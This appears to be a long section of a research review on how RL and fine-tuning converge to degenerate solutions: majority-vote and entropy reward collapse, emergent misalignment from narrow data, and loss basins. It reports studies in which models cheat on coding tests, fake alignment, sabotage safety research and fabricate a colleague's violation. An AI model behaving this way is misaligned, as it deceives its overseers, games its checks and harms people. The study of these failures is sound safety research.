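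Rewards computed from a model's own confidence or outputs change with every update to the policy, so an answer that becomes more likely can also earn a higher reward. This doesn't happen with a reward model, because its scores stay the same throughout a run.

### What the theorem on majority voting proves

He and colleagues prove where majority-vote training on a single problem ends up. Let p be the probability that the model's solution ends in the majority answer. Suppose each round of training fully solves the KL-regularized problem, with divergence measured from the latest policy. By the general formula for the optimum, the round multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales, which gives

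p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1 and a starting share of 0.40, the share rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The majority answer's share then converges to 1, and in later rounds the remainder shrinks by a roughly constant factor, which is e^(−1/β) if every round reaches its optimum. In the limit, the model gives only solutions that end in the first majority answer. If every round reaches its optimum, these solutions keep the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. The proof doesn't establish this for partial updates, which could also shift probability toward the more common solutions, as Sinha and colleagues found for answers with equal rewards.

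The result depends on measuring divergence from the latest policy. If the reference stays fixed at the starting model, the first round still ends at 0.64, but the second round leaves the share unchanged because the reward and reference, and therefore the optimum, are the same. But a fixed reference prevents near-certainty only if the penalty is strong. At β = 0.2, the fixed-reference optimum already gives the majority answer 99% of the probability.

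He and colleagues checked the assumption that the majority answer stays the same during training, using four problems and drawing 1,024 answers per update. The majority answers never changed, and their shares rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates. Their ordinary training runs draw only eight answers per problem, which makes the vote much less reliable. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, a vote among eight samples, with ties broken at random, picks the less common answer 39% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this chance variation from cases in which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Its method for reducing the chance variation matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 settings.

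A larger difficulty is that the theorem treats each problem separately. If every problem settled on its first majority answer, accuracy would level off at the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is often well above its single-answer accuracy. In real training, accuracy can end up above or below this predicted plateau. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on 30 competition problems, its single-answer accuracy reached 68.1%, although a vote among 1,024 of the starting model's answers was right on only 50.8% of the problems. Longer training on larger datasets usually ends far below the predicted plateau.

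### Five rewards on one model

For their main comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, using GRPO with eight sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty. They measured true accuracy on three sets of competition problems. With majority vote as the reward, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained on correct answers, but then fell while the reward kept rising.

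The researchers varied four settings for each reward: sampling temperature, the number of sampled answers, the KL penalty, and the mini-batch size, which determines how many updates the model makes before it samples new answers. With the majority-vote reward, the smallest mini-batches led to collapse within 20 steps, because most updates used votes from an outdated version of the model. Drawing 32 answers per problem led to collapse within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the full pass through the data. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

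Other groups have seen the same rise and fall. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training for self-consistency at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but then led models to optimize consistency at the expense of correctness. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), training with majority-vote and entropy rewards peaked early on two Qwen3 models and a Llama model, and accuracy under majority vote soon fell to zero. A variant designed for stability improved more steadily.

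He et al. describe the pattern as universal, but their appendix contains a partial exception. Self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much, whether they sampled few or many answers, and mini-batch size made little difference. This stability doesn't extend to every model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that on math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable under majority vote but collapsed under self-certainty after about 200 steps. On science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed under both rewards.

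### Gradual decline, very short answers and repetition

The five rewards led the same starting model to three different failures. Majority vote and self-certainty produced a gradual decline, with no collapse during the first pass through the data. Sequence probability produced very short answers. Both entropy rewards made the model repeat itself.

The formulas explain the second and third failures. Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, so a short answer scores higher even when it omits necessary reasoning. Averaging the log-probability over positions removes this bias, but the model can raise the average by adding predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model appends 300 tokens of repetition with an average of −0.01, the overall average rises to about −0.13.

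He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over the length of the answer would probably reduce the bias toward short answers. But this average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition in their comparison. The correction would therefore remove one degenerate solution, short answers, but encourage another, repetition.

These results are compatible with the paper's theoretical conclusion that all such rewards converge toward sharpening the model's initial distribution. Sharpening means that a model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs, so models can all sharpen and still end up with different behavior. For example, a model that always gives a two-word answer, one that always repeats a phrase and one that always gives a full solution have all become sharper.

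The argument that extends the majority-vote result to other rewards also has a gap. In the proof sketch by He and colleagues, a more probable answer always earns a higher reward. This holds for sequence probability but not for the trajectory-level average. For example, a two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25 and an average log-probability of −0.69. A 20-token answer with 0.9 per token has a lower total probability, 0.12, but a higher average, −0.105. The trajectory-level reward is therefore higher for the less probable answer, so training can move the model away from the answer that was initially more probable.

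Results from one starting model are enough to refute the strong form of the convergence claim, that models reach the same degenerate solution whatever the reward. The two entropy rewards are evidence for a weaker form, since their different formulas led to the same repetition, though both formulas average over positions. The comparison doesn't show whether a different starting model would also become terse under sequence probability or repetitive under the entropy rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared four confidence-based rewards on computer programs and likewise found early gains, later reinforcement of wrong solutions, and different failure modes across methods.

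### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues tested whether the early gains come from correcting mistakes by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random math problems. They trained for 100 passes with the trajectory-level entropy reward and tracked the answer the model gives when it always writes its most likely next token. That answer went from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it.

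Training on one problem can still change the answer to another. The researchers trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. In each case, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Those were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may be unusually easy to correct.

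*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how wrong votes can still produce useful updates. Training sums the updates from a batch of problems and applies them to the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the errors in different votes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, while the useful parts of the updates add up.

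Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers on the same samples, using five Qwen and Llama models. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within measurement error. They then corrupted the correct labels. Flipping about 20% at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced its cosine with the correct update to 0.29. When the length rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so on average the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. The damage depends far more on whether the errors push the update in the same direction across problems than on how many errors there are.

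This explains gains beyond the starting model's majority vote. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems, and after 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of them. But similar individual updates did not produce equally good models. On a broader set of 500 problems, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-generated labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. The runs were far too short to show whether the errors still cancel near the point of collapse.

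### Why small datasets avoided collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while all runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. Across three seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

Training on 32 problems, chosen because the starting model's majority answer was wrong, still improved accuracy on two sets of competition problems. It also reinforced the wrong answers, and after 100 steps none of the votes on the training problems were correct. The researchers suggest that a small dataset changes the model's behavior only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

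Another reason may be that training on a small dataset eventually stops updating the model. Once all eight answers to a problem agree, they earn equal rewards, so GRPO makes no update from that problem. A run of 600 steps repeats 32 problems often enough to reach this point on nearly all of them.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the threshold mathematically. In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers and two parameters, one of its own and one shared with all the other problems. A problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, so each problem takes longer to settle as N grows. The shared parameter receives signal from every problem and moves all the answers in the same direction. If the model favors each answer on half the problems, the signals to the shared parameter cancel at first, but a small imbalance then grows as long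 as enough problems are undecided. With three sampled answers per problem, a problem is undecided when its more likely answer has a probability below about 0.79.

A larger dataset therefore gives the imbalance more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the imbalance becomes large enough to switch every problem to the same answer. This critical number is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence. In one set of simulations with λ = 0.1, it was about 536. The initial majority was correct on 80% of problems, and accuracy stayed near 80% below the critical number but fell to 50% above it. He and colleagues used a similar number of problems, 512, but this is a coincidence, because the critical number ranged from 60 to 5,750 for other values of λ.

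Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. The transformer never collapsed when it was built so that shifts common to all inputs cancel out. Adding a shared output bias brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the failure in small networks, but Ding did not test pretrained language models. Predictions from the initial network also underestimated the risk of collapse. One network that they indicated would be stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

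One of Ding's mitigations was a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. It stopped the transformer from giving the same answer to everything, but the network instead became confident in a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance. This result bears on the convergence claim because it shows that the majority-vote reward had more than one degenerate solution, and that the network could reach another when the first was blocked.

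### Checking answers instead of confidence

He and colleagues argue that rewards based on checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, are better suited to long training because their reliability doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Their own test covered only Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target, which is easy to check even when it is hard to find.

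The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression was correct, and this verdict became the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered while true performance kept rising.

The result shows that a model can give itself a useful reward when checking is much easier than solving. The experiment did not test a checker independent of the model, and it covered only one kind of puzzle. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The self-graded math training by Rentschler and Roberts collapsed only in much longer runs, so the Countdown runs may have been too short to rule out a late failure.

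### The starting model and the training settings

He and colleagues conclude that the starting model, not engineering choices, determines when collapse occurs. They say the most important property of the starting model is whether its confident answers tend to be correct. To measure this, they trained seven models by majority vote and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those based on correct answers. In a fast version of the test with identical settings for every model, this happened after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, so the test can help developers choose a starting model while generating less than a fifth as many tokens as that training would.

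The order of the models stayed fairly stable when the settings changed, which supports part of the conclusion. But for Qwen3-1.7B-Base alone, changing the settings moved collapse from within 20 steps to around 1,000, a wider range than the one across the seven models.

It is less clear which features of a starting model matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout training, while the figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-1.7B remained stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that entropy rewards are sensitive to how uncertain the model is at the start. In Ding's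 model, fewer training problems are enough to collapse an uncertain starting model, because more of its answers are still undecided.

The tuning results lend some support to the threshold claim, since most of the settings tested only postponed collapse. However, He and colleagues did not test whether a small number of correct answers would prevent collapse, as they did in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments. Small datasets also prevented collapse throughout a 600-step run.

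### Repeated training on a model's own text

Models can also degrade without any explicit reward. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on model-generated text for ten generations, with five random seeds. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original base model and trained on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model.

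The five LLaMA-2 runs became more similar. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between seeds, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. The next table compares the text at generation ten. The word-frequency exponent measures how steeply frequency falls from common words to rare ones. Verb regularity is the share of verb forms that are regular, which rises when a model writes "swimmed" for "swam". Systematicity measures how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

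| Measure | Original text | LLaMA-2, range of five seeds | Mistral, average | LLaMA-2 with quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency exponent | 1.07 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Verb regularity | 0.62 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues call the generation-ten state an attractor. One of their controls resembles a test of whether training returns to the same solution after being moved away from it. They started other LLaMA-2 runs from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, which had a systematicity of 0.52. By generation ten, systematicity had fallen to 0.33. Runs that started from ordinary text reached 0.31, so the two starting texts led to similar results on this measure.

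The runs had not settled, though. Systematicity was still falling by about 0.023 per generation between generations seven and ten, faster than between generations three and five. Guo and colleagues estimate that the process would not be 95% complete until generation 17.

The end state also depended on how they selected the text. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no significant difference, but keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest for answering questions, internal consistency and ease of summarizing produced the much less degraded results in the last column. This filtering still had a large effect at generation ten, when the unfiltered text had deteriorated most.

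Every generation restarts from the same base model, so the experiment can show that random variation and the original text lose influence over time, but not that different models share an end state. The theory behind the experiment predicts that repeated learning brings out the learner's own biases, so models with different biases should reach different end states. Mistral changed in the same directions as LLaMA-2, but all three of its averages fell just outside the LLaMA-2 ranges. It was also changing more slowly, so its results might enter those ranges after more generations or settle at a separate end state.

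## Fine-tuning experiments in which narrow training produces broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports these figures and the result of the main control, in which the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. This contrast may depend on the model. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

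Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, reckless sports recommendations and even unpopular tastes in music. These results bear on the convergence claim because different datasets seem to produce a broad behavior that none of them contains. They aren't strictly examples of overoptimization, though, because the model imitates examples and there is no proxy reward to exploit.

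### Why training favors the broad solution

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad medical advice and otherwise behaving normally. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) examines why training produces broad misalignment instead. In its experiment, a chat model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

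Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Broad misalignment reached zero only when the team diluted the bad advice about twelvefold, and at that level the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by penalizing changes outside medicine directly. They wrote parallel examples on other subjects and trained the model to minimize

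loss on the bad medical advice + λ · (KL divergence from the original model on the other subjects),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. With a smaller λ, some models only appeared narrow. When the team scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made, general misalignment appeared, so training had learned it but kept it too weak to notice.

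The team compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the activations at one layer, and two sizes of low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and reached it with a smaller change. To measure stability, they replaced the learned parameters x with

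√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss of the narrow solution rose more.

The team then removed the KL term from narrow models and continued training on the medical data. Both the vector and the adapters returned to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. The attractor idea predicts this return after displacement. The result also means that the narrow solution is not stable under the medical loss alone.

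Conversely, when the team added the KL term to a generally misaligned model, training eventually reached the narrow solution. Training therefore moves toward whichever solution its objective favors, and it can leave either one. This counts against the threshold claim, since the mitigation worked even after the model had become generally misaligned. But the protection is lost if the KL term is removed and training on the harmful data continues. The experiment doesn't show whether later training on harmless data would also make a narrowly misaligned model generally misaligned.

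Surprisingly, a model misaligned on every subject predicts bad medical advice better than one misaligned only in medicine. The team's tentative explanation is that the narrow model must first recognize a medical question, and rare misses raise the training loss sharply. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Suppose the narrow model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the other 5%, while the general model always gives it 0.7. The narrow model then has a higher average probability (0.86 against 0.70) but also a higher average loss (0.45 against 0.36). But language models recognize medical questions easily, so it's unclear why the narrow model would miss one in twenty.

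### Looking for another solution

If training reaches the general solution only because of the path it happens to take, a different learning-rate schedule might avoid it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some lowered the rate smoothly, and others restarted it or moved it up and down in cycles. The researchers looked for a run with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run.

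With 24 test questions, the largest such difference in score was about 17 points out of 100. It fell to between 1.5 and 4.1 points on the two largest sets, which had 200 and 320 questions, so most of it was probably noise. On the 320-question set, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that fitted the bad advice more closely also tended to be more misaligned. However, changing the schedule is only a small change to training, and this search covered one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may have reached one local minimum or several that all produce broad misalignment.

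They also examined whether fine-tuning merely removes safety training and returns the model to its pretrained state. On the 320 questions, all seven fine-tuned models they checked had average scores significantly different from the pretrained model's. The correlation between fine-tuned and pretrained scores across questions averaged only 0.30. Some tendencies from pretraining seem to survive, but the broad solution is not simply the pretrained model. The comparison is imperfect because a pretrained model was not trained to follow instructions and needs differently worded prompts.

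Alternating between harmful and safe training data also tests whether a model returns to the same solution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples and did not come back in the third phase, which suggested that good behavior was the attractor. But the safe answers happened to be much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model realigned much more slowly in the second phase and became misaligned again in the third.

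### Whether different datasets produce the same behavior

Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a single number, the share of answers to a few general questions that a judge model rates as misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions from each dataset's own subject. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, the score is

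(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5.

Models with the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the largest gap on any one behavior had a median of 0.28. Retesting the same model on a different sample of questions typically produced a gap of 0.07. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. The overall rate correlates at 0.84 with the average amount of change, so it is a reasonable measure of how misaligned a model has become, but it is a poor guide to which behaviors have changed.

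The differences shrank among the most misaligned models. Five fine-tuned models with overall rates between 45% and 48% had largely overlapping scores across the eight behaviors. Convergence would produce a similar overlap, but Domingues and colleagues warn of a ceiling effect, since models near the top of the scale have less room to differ. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they don't know how much the behaviors vary between random seeds.

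Susceptibility also varied between starting models, from an average score of 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The Qwen result may come from the fine-tuning method, because the adapters could not modify some of the components this model uses to combine information across a text.

### Shared attention heads in three fine-tuned models

Models that misbehave in similar ways could be using different parts of their networks. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looks for common parts in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. It focuses on attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

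For each model, they took the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, which gave a direction in activation space. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original's activations moved in that direction. They ranked 368 heads this way for each model.

Three heads were in the top five of all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected overlap among all three would be about 0.001 heads. However, random draws are an easy baseline to beat, because the models share a starting point and some heads may have large effects after almost any fine-tuning.

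Next, as each model generated its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's outputs. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

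The answers did not become less coherent. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, so these heads are only part of the cause.

They also tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model by putting one model's head outputs into another. They measured how strongly the receiving model preferred the misaligned answer in fixed pairs. On a scale where 0 is the effect of the original model's heads and 1 is the effect of the receiving model's own, the transplanted heads scored between 0.59 and 1.19 on average. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least on text that another model has already written.

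The evidence for these findings is thin. The replacement and transfer tests used nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in the replacement test. All three models came from one base model, with one training run each, and the medical model wrote the fixed answers used to find the heads. Haseeb and Tahir therefore can't say whether other architectures, or even other seeds, would show the same overlap.

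### Where the similarity stops

The medical, financial and sports datasets also share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the model gives it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that format strongly affects misalignment. In fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The researchers also rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content and trained a Qwen model on each version. The two resulting directions had a similarity of only 0.46. Converting the data from advice or chat to code, or the reverse, cut misalignment rates by about half on average.

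A countermeasure built for one misaligned model can make another worse, even when both started from the same base model. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the farther a test question was from the training data. They measured each question's distance from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Base models instructed to act maliciously showed no such consistent pattern. Fine-tuning seems to spread bad behavior outward from the training data rather than change the model's character as a whole.

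Nadaf's experiments support more sharing than this, though they cover only one model. Nadaf ran the Qwen model, before any fine-tuning, on identical answers, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations shared a small set of directions across four subjects, including code. Removing these directions at every step of fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%.

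Nadaf's intervention also eliminated the bad advice that the data had taught. Soligo and colleagues' narrow models still gave bad advice, so their KL term separates the narrow behavior from the broad one, whereas Nadaf's method may remove both together. However, both of Nadaf's measures use the same judge's alignment scores, so the two results are not independent.

In this model, preventing the broad solution from forming was much easier than removing it after training. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already fine-tuned model as it wrote its answers, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. Editing the weights after training reduced misalignment even less. In one test, adding the directions back to the activations of an edited model restored the bad behavior at the same strength as in an unedited model. However, Nadaf did not test one promising set of weight directions.

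### Reward hacking as the narrow behavior

In reinforcement learning, the narrow bad behavior that leads to emergent misalignment can itself be a degenerate solution, which links emergent misalignment to overoptimization. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. The tasks came from Anthropic's own training, and the models knew about the exploits from prompts or from synthetic documents used in earlier training. In separate tests, the models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Telling the models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the broader misalignment, although the models still cheated.

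Attempts to repeat the result on open models have had mixed success. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three built-in exploits (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most settings. When the models had only read about the exploits in synthetic documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

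Broad misalignment appeared mainly in two of their tests. In one, a model could benefit by fabricating a violation by a human colleague. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained with the documents did this in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in another. In the same runs, it gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' general questions only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. The published overall scores understate the effect because they divide the sum of the four test rates by six, apparently counting two discarded tests as zeros. A plain average of the four would be 50% higher.

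A later experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B used a much more varied set of software tasks, and the models were not told about any exploits. Both found exploits on their own and used some of them on unfamiliar tasks. Tests of broader misalignment showed almost no change.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce broad misalignment from narrow training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Runs that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned on a mixture of simulated conversations and workplace scenarios, while runs that never learned to cheat did not.

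| Models | How they learned of the exploits | Training tasks | Broad misalignment after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Prompts or documents | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Clear |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompts, documents or both | Contest problems with three exploits | Inconsistent, mostly in two tests |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | By trial and error | Varied software tasks with many exploits | Almost none |
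| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts, with documents in some runs | 103 problems with incorrect tests | Clear |

### What could explain the mixed results

The starting model probably explains part of the difference. Llama-3.3-70B was the second most susceptible of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested. Olmo may be harder to misalign, since Golechha and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score by only about 4 percentage points when they fine-tuned it on insecure code. But Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both became broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code and not after learning to cheat through reinforcement learning, so for those two the type of training made the difference.

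Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had memorized three exploits instead of learning a general habit of cheating, and expected more varied exploits to cause more misalignment. Later results don't support that prediction. The most varied tasks produced the least misalignment, while a few simple exploits were enough to misalign Llama. But the experiments used different models, so variety may not explain the difference.

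The KL penalty is another possible explanation. When Golechha and colleagues added one, their models still learned to cheat but became less misaligned, and they more often pretended in their reasoning to solve the problem honestly. This comparison involved few runs. A KL penalty also can't explain the Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B result, because that training had no penalty and still produced almost no broad misalignment.

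What a model has learned to associate with cheating may matter more. The only experiment with almost no effect was also the only one in which the models were told nothing about the exploits. Telling a model about an exploit beforehand, especially with an instruction not to use it, could lead the model to associate using it with other kinds of bad conduct. But condemning cheating is not enough to produce broader misalignment. When the researchers added a strongly worded warning against cheating partway through training, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still became no more misaligned in other respects.

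Jose and Stastny provide more direct evidence, because they changed how training described cheating while keeping the model and the task the same. With an inoculation prompt, Llama still learned to cheat but ended up about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Two models can therefore find the same degenerate solution and generalize from it differently. Contrary to the threshold claim, the benefit persisted even when the models cheated on nearly every problem. Longer training would have added little pressure, since GRPO makes almost no updates once every attempt succeeds. Golechha and colleagues had less success with inoculation. In their one experiment on the smaller Olmo model, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest misalignment rates on two of the evaluations.

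Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same lesson before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

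Another set of documents associated cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not seem to make. Once the model trained on them learned to cheat, its moral reasoning became more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than undo an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad conduct that a model presumably learns in pretraining. On this account, different models become misaligned in similar ways partly because they learned similar associations from human text. The evidence comes from one model and adapters trained on a modest number of documents, so a larger or more specific set might still undo the old link.

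## Measurements of whether trained weights share one low-loss region

If differently trained models behave alike, training may have moved their weights to the same place. Researchers treat a network's loss, the error that training reduces, as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is the height. A basin is a low region that a path cannot leave without climbing.

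The usual test of whether models A and B share a basin follows the straight line between their weights. The mixed model at fraction λ has weights λA + (1−λ)B, and the loss barrier is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λA + (1−λ)B) − [λ·L(A) + (1−λ)·L(B)] },

where L is the loss on a chosen dataset. The barrier is therefore the most that the path rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses. If it is close to zero, the models are linearly connected. For a language model with loss in nats per token, a barrier of 0.18 means that the worst mixed model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability than the original models do, on a geometric average. A barrier of 1.5 means 78% less.

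### Why identical functions can look far apart

A barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The network computes the absolute value of x with weights 1 and −1, and also with weights −1 and 1, which swap the neurons' roles. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. If the loss is the mean squared error in predicting the absolute values of 1 and −1, both networks have a loss of 0 and the barrier between them is 1. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other removes the barrier without changing what the network computes. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so two independently trained networks will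 almost never use the same one.

In 2018, two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, separately found that curved or bent paths of nearly constant loss often join independently trained networks, even where the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found that a straight line is enough if the networks share enough of their early training. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. Loss stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the trained copies if the split came late enough, at about 3% of training for a small image classifier and 20% for a larger one.

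Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model resemble these copies. Two of them may be in the same basin because they share pretraining, so finding them there doesn't show that fine-tuning drew them together.

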